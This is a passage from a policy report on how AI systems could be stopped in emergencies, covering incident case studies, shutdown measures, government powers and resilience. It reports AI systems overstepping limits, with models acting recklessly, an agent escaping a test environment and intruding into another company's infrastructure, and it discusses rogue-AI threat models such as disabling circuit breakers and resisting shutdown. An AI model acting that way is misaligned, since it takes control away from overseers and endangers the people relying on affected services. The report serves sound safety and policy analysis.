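Only the Knight report clearly supports the finding that authority was unclear. More often, someone had good reason to stop or move the system but lacked the means. Lemkin could order a freeze but not enforce it, and the dispatchers could ask Waymo to move a car but had to wait for somebody to answer. All of them would count as overseers in a broad sense, but none had control when they needed it.

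The evidence on testing is mixed. Knight had no incident procedure for its staff to rehearse, and Anthropic and its partner had not properly verified the network cut-off. Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, but the training did not help dispatchers when the hotline was overwhelmed. This suggests that rehearsals should include many calls at once.

### The limits of case evidence

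A single case can disprove the claim that a countermeasure always works, but cases like these cannot show how often countermeasures fail, however many are collected. People seldom report a successful stop, because little happens afterwards. If a firm's kill switch works 990 times and fails 10 times, outsiders may hear only about the 10 failures. According to a footnote in the SEC's order, one of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when they exceeded their limits. The order does not state how often the shutdown had worked, since it was not part of the failure.

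Waymo's figures are an exception because they include successes, such as the 7,000 dark signals that its cars crossed. But Waymo has an interest in the outcome, and it told its regulator that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues for new rules to address. The other main sources also have interests. San Francisco wanted access to Waymo's data, Lemkin was an aggrieved customer, and Anthropic was investigating itself. The city's count of 42 incidents is probably too low, because its staff were too busy with the emergency to log every blocked street.

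Investigators also reconstruct causes after they know the outcome. Hindsight makes the 97 e-mails at Knight look like an obvious alarm, but the order does not state how many other automated messages the same people received that month. If they routinely got hundreds of harmless ones, they could be expected to ignore these too, and telling staff to read their e-mail would not have fixed much. The SEC's view that a second technician could have caught the missing server is both plausible and hard to test because everyone now knows which server to check.

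Even a well-informed investigator may revise its explanation of an incident. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models, in their written reasoning, treated the outside systems as simulated. By September, after rerunning the models and examining their internal activity, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It acknowledged that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. METR's investigation, which Anthropic has agreed to support with access to records and staff, may change the explanation again.

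## Emergency measures beyond a single system

Knight Capital, Waymo and Anthropic wanted to stop their systems once they understood what was going wrong. An emergency would be harder to handle if the operator could not stop the system, or refused to. A government might then order the developer to withdraw a model, cut the power to a data centre or, at the extreme, shut down networks across a country. Nobody has yet used the broadest of these measures against an AI system, so the evidence about them comes from scenarios, exercises and plans. These can reveal that a government lacks the authority it needs or that a timetable is impossible, but not how often a plan would work.

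### The steps a response needs

To shut down an AI system in an emergency, somebody has to detect that something is wrong, identify the system responsible, decide, with legal authority, to act, reach the hardware or network it runs on, and keep essential services going while it is off. If each of these five steps works 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, the whole response works only 59% of the time.

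Detection is already weak. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research institute RAND Europe, found that governments and developers have no common framework for recognising a loss of control. Loss of control here means that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic consequences. Detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, which independent evaluators rarely check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports a similar result from two tabletop exercises in 2025, set at a leading AI laboratory, in which monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

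Attribution, or working out who or what is responsible, can take longer than detection. In the exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it only in the second turn, about a week later in the game. Attribution emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. A government that wrongly blames another state might retaliate against that state while the AI system continues the attack.

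A real incident in July 2026 raised the same problem on a small scale. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July that it had detected and contained an autonomous agent inside its infrastructure, relying largely on its own AI-based defences. Five days later OpenAI, whose models were involved, disclosed that they had escaped from a test environment. The gap between the announcements doesn't show how long it took to trace the agent to OpenAI. The victim of such an intrusion can remove the agent only from its own machines, and has to find the developer before anyone can stop the agent at its source.

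Somani and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider making incident reporting mandatory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades the warning signs. At level 2, isolated incidents occur while systems are in use. At level 4, incidents are widespread, or there is evidence of deliberate concealment or measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. A scale like this could supply the missing thresholds if governments attached an action to each level, but they would have to act well before level 5.

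To be effective, a decision to stop an AI-driven activity must reach every part of it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, regard an off switch as a practical safeguard when a model runs on known infrastructure, but one that may be insufficient when the activity is spread over several organisations. They therefore treat control as a property of the whole arrangement of models, infrastructure, institutions and people. Control depends on whether people can observe the harmful activity, locate its sources and isolate them, whether anyone has effective authority to do so, how much society depends on the system, and whether independent fallbacks exist.

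Dependence on an AI system can undermine control without removing anyone's formal authority. A hospital may have the right and the means to switch off a system that allocates beds, but leave it running because nobody remembers how to do the job by hand. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and tested transition procedures. Independence matters because a backup on the same cloud service as the original will probably fail with it.

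Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis is conceptual. It gives no way to score or combine the six factors, so a government cannot use it to calculate whether it could stop a given system. It is more useful as a list of questions for an exercise. They also point out that the steps need not happen in strict order. An automatic limit can act on a warning before anyone understands the cause, which saves time but means acting on weaker evidence.

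### Narrow and broad measures

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts emergency measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 affects at most a single data centre. Class 1 restricts networks, computing or robots more widely, and Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power. The table splits Class 0 in two because withdrawing a model and powering down a building affect different things.

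| Measure | Who has to act | What may keep running | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a model from service | The developer | Copies outside the developer's control | Customers lose the service |
| Powering down one data centre | Its operator | The same system in other data centres | Unrelated services in the building stop |
| Restricting networks or computing across regions (Class 1) | Governments, network and cloud companies | Copies on local machines or abroad | Wide economic disruption |
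| Shutting down critical infrastructure (Class 2) | The highest political authorities | Equipment with its own power supply | Loss of medical care, food and water |

Gruetzemacher bases the choice between automatic and deliberate measures on what caused the loss of control. An accidental loss of control, such as trading agents driving one another into a spiral, stops once the agents are disconnected, so he would use automatic circuit breakers that are easy to reset, like the trading halts on stock exchanges. If a system is actively working against people, he proposes increasingly severe steps, each approved by a higher authority than the last. People would keep each restriction in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

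This makes sense if the people in charge know which kind of incident they face, but they may not know in the first hours. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework and accepts that the two kinds can overlap. He considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 incidents because a false alarm would do so much damage.

The narrowest measure has been tried once in practice. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But NEPIC's *Kill switches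 in artificial intelligence* explains that Anthropic could not separate American users from others, so it disabled both models for every customer.

*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the export control order followed a warning from Amazon that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other companies' public models. The government let selected organisations use Mythos again after two weeks and lifted the controls on 30 June.

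The episode shows that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn from customers within about a day if the developer complies. It also shows that an order can have a much wider effect than its wording requires because the company lacks finer controls. It doesn't show what would happen if an operator refused or a model acted by itself. Withdrawing a model from customers doesn't necessarily end its use inside the company, and OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, not from a product.

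Powering down a data centre needs less cooperation from the developer but may achieve less. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. A-Team Insight says the same of the applications that companies build on these models, which may also depend on outside services. Shutting down one data centre may stop the work there while the application continues elsewhere. A shutdown is most useful early on, when a system still depends on machines that people can identify.

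Openly released weights limit both measures, because neither the developer nor a power cut at one site can stop all the downloaded copies. Somani and colleagues add that people can modify such models with little oversight, so nobody may notice a dangerous version until it causes harm. Class 1 measures also assume that the system depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, which may not be true of copies on private computers around the world. The best open models are only some months behind the strongest closed ones, so if a government withdraws a closed model because of what it can do, an open model with the same ability may be in circulation within a year or so.

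### RAND's assessment of global options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered what the United States could do if narrower measures were no longer enough. He assumed that a rogue AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and that the authorities had judged it an imminent and catastrophic threat. He examined three options that could conceivably have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice: high-altitude nuclear explosions, an internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. For each, he asked what would have to be true for it to work.

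A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer found the pulse's effect on modern equipment highly uncertain, partly because the buildings around large computers would shield them. Strong effects cover only about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The damage to power grids could leave people less able to respond than the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. He concluded that using them against an AI may not be viable.

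The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to keep copies of the system from spreading and coordinating. However, the internet has no central switch, and many of the organisations that would have to act are outside the United States. Physically disconnecting it would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and some routes would probably remain. Hospitals, banks and emergency services would lose connections they rely on. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

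The AI tools would either compete with the rogue system for computing power or hunt it down and delete it. Vermeer considers them more likely to work than the other options and less destructive, but highly speculative. The hunter would need enough freedom to defeat a capable opponent while remaining under human control, and he suspects it may be impossible to have both. Somebody would also have to establish, during a catastrophe, that the hunter could be trusted. The hunter might have an advantage in computing power, because its operators could give it entire data centres while the rogue system would have to use whatever it could find.

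Vermeer concluded that existing tools may be ineffective against a rogue AI that has spread globally. He recommended planning and coordinating with other countries beforehand, and stressed the importance of preventing such a crisis.

These conclusions apply only to measures that have global reach and can be taken unilaterally. Vermeer deliberately left out the measures with the best chance of working early, such as cutting power to particular data centres or separating networks, and considers them likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy. His paper is therefore good evidence against relying on a dramatic last resort, but it provides little evidence about a coordinated response in the first hours, before the system has spread.

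Gruetzemacher, one of the reviewers of Vermeer's paper, warns that even after a successful shutdown, the emergency may start again if people restore power and networks while copies of the system survive. He therefore separates containment from "threat neutralization", which means making sure that the system cannot resume. The surest method would be to keep the restrictions permanently or replace the affected equipment, but he doubts that anyone would choose either short of a near-existential disaster. A plan that covers only the shutdown would leave officials under growing pressure to reconnect, with no agreed test of when it is safe.

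### Who can order a shutdown

The European Union has the most explicit standing power over general-purpose models. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Before requesting such measures, it may evaluate the model and hold a structured dialogue with the provider. This procedure suits a dispute lasting weeks better than a failure that spreads in minutes.

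NEPIC points to a separate power in Article 79(5), which lets authorities order the withdrawal of a high-risk system in certain circumstances. It is unclear how that would work if the system runs outside the EU and the harm occurs inside it.

In the United States, the June order used export controls. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this an escalation in their use, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) describes the order as unprecedented. Export controls are poorly suited to stopping a dangerous system because they govern which foreigners may receive a technology, not whether it is safe to run. If Anthropic had been able to identify its American users, it could have kept serving them. According to NEPIC, American technology companies want a new law with objective and transparent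 rules for kill switches.

Some members of Congress want to prevent the emergency instead. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a November 2026 article in Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objected in the headline that the ban would criminalise today's AI. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

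Britain has export controls too, but NEPIC notes that they would not directly stop a British company from using British technology at home. TIME quotes Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, as warning that officials would be "scrambling to find levers" in old legislation after an AI disaster. The Centre wants the government to have emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*.

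The Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a more drastic power. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or the AI systems running in them. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Members of several parties support the amendment, but A-Team Insight reported that the government had not endorsed it. The Commons had not considered it by early June.

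The amendment covers more of the practical steps than most official texts. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, and regular exercises would test whether they could receive one safely and act on it. Ministers would have secure channels for sending orders. After a shutdown, a data centre would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before it could reopen.

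The definitions, though, limit the power to AI systems that a substantial number of people in Britain or providers of essential services can use. A model that escaped during a company's internal tests might therefore fall outside the power, however dangerous it was. The minister also couldn't shut down a data centre in another country.

Under China's 2023 measures on generative AI, regulators can order a provider to suspend a service if the provider seriously breaks the rules or refuses to correct a breach. China's Cybersecurity Law allows the authorities to temporarily restrict network communications in particular areas during a major public-security incident, if the State Council approves. These powers resemble Class 0 and Class 1 measures, although they were not designed for an AI system that resists control.

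All these powers depend on a company, data centre or network operator within the government's reach. Governments could not use them to recall an open model from private computers, and several governments might have to act at nearly the same time against a system that runs in several countries. Somani and colleagues recommend closer international coordination for such cases. Governments would have to arrange it beforehand, because negotiating over jurisdiction could take longer than the emergency.

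### Whether late countermeasures are worth building

People who favour prevention doubt that any late countermeasure would work against a very capable system. Such a system might anticipate the response while people were still trying to agree on what was happening. Mathematical arguments do not prove that control is impossible, but Vermeer's assessment supports the doubt about late countermeasures once a system has spread. If no remedy is likely to work at that stage, the safest course is to prevent a system from reaching it.

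To ban superintelligence, legislators would have to define it before anyone has built it, and the objection in Reason shows how easily a definition might catch existing systems. Developers in other countries would also have to comply for the ban to work. Even a perfect ban would not prevent emergencies caused by ordinary agents, so a country that adopted one would still need a way to stop those emergencies.

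Gruetzemacher argues that societies should build resilience because governments can start now, without first solving alignment or agreeing to slow AI development. Some of this work would protect infrastructure from AI, for example by giving power plants physical shutdown controls that only people can operate. The rest would make emergency measures less harmful, for example by providing reserves of food and medicine or backup power supplies. Leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable.

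A simple calculation shows how this works. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, q the chance that the shutdown stops it, H the harm that this would prevent and C the cost of the shutdown. Ordering it is worthwhile if

p × q × H > C

Suppose that the harm from the threat (H) is 1,000, the cost of a shutdown (C) is 10, and the chance that the shutdown works (q) is 20%. Leaders should then order the shutdown once they think the threat is at least 5% likely. If better preparation cuts the cost to 2, the threshold falls to 1%, and they can act much earlier. But if the cost stays at 10 and q is only 2%, as a sceptic might expect against a very capable system, the threshold rises to 50%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about q, for which nobody has good evidence. The formula also leaves out the possibility, which Vermeer warns about, that a shutdown could weaken people more than the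 AI.

The researchers who agreed on safety priorities in Singapore in 2026 made societal resilience a priority alongside risk assessment, safe development and control, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They recommend that companies and governments prepare for AI-assisted cyber and biological attacks and share incident reports, as competing aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. They acknowledge that unknown incidents are hard to prepare for, and that resilience improves with practice but there are few chances to get it. Handling today's smaller incidents well is one of those chances.

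*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* gives a further reason to protect infrastructure. Defences that could stop a superintelligence during an attack would work whether the system was misaligned or was obeying a criminal, a hostile state or a company trying to seize power. They would also reduce the danger from open models, which an order to a developer cannot do. The benefit would be enormous, but that is not evidence that such defences are possible.

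Gruetzemacher also suggests that strong defences might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, because it would be less sure of success. This seems a weak basis for policy, because it assumes the system would weigh its chances carefully, and he acknowledges that a system that expects to be replaced soon might take large risks.

Prevention and response are compatible in practice. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, Sobel argues that emergency powers should be created because superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, backs his amendment.

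Others worry more about the people who would have the power to shut systems down. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic had fallen out with the US government earlier in 2026, after refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This does not show that the June order was a reprisal, and Amazon's warning gave the government a security reason to act. But when an order lacks detailed reasons, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it is a security measure or a reprisal.

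The terms on which the government lifted the controls raise a similar concern. According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards and future model releases. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he accepted the need for extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". The episode also showed other countries that the US government could, without warning, cut off a service their businesses relied on.

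Sobel's amendment tries to limit such abuse without slowing the first response. The minister would have to report to Parliament, with reasons, within seven days of ordering a shutdown. If the government then used force of law against an operator that had failed in its duties, for example by closing its premises, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. The amendment requires notice only of action already taken, although Computer Weekly describes a duty to give operators as much notice as possible. Review afterwards is probably the best compromise for a real emergency, since a hearing beforehand could take longer than the failure. It offers less protection against a shutdown meant to last only a few days, such as one timed to silence a service before an election.

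A shutdown mechanism can also attract attackers. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect the system if anyone tampers with them, so that a rogue AI cannot keep itself running by disabling them. But a hostile state or a criminal could then cause an outage by tampering with a breaker. Data centres that serve hospitals or power grids would therefore need strong protection for the breakers and a tested way to keep those services running when one trips.
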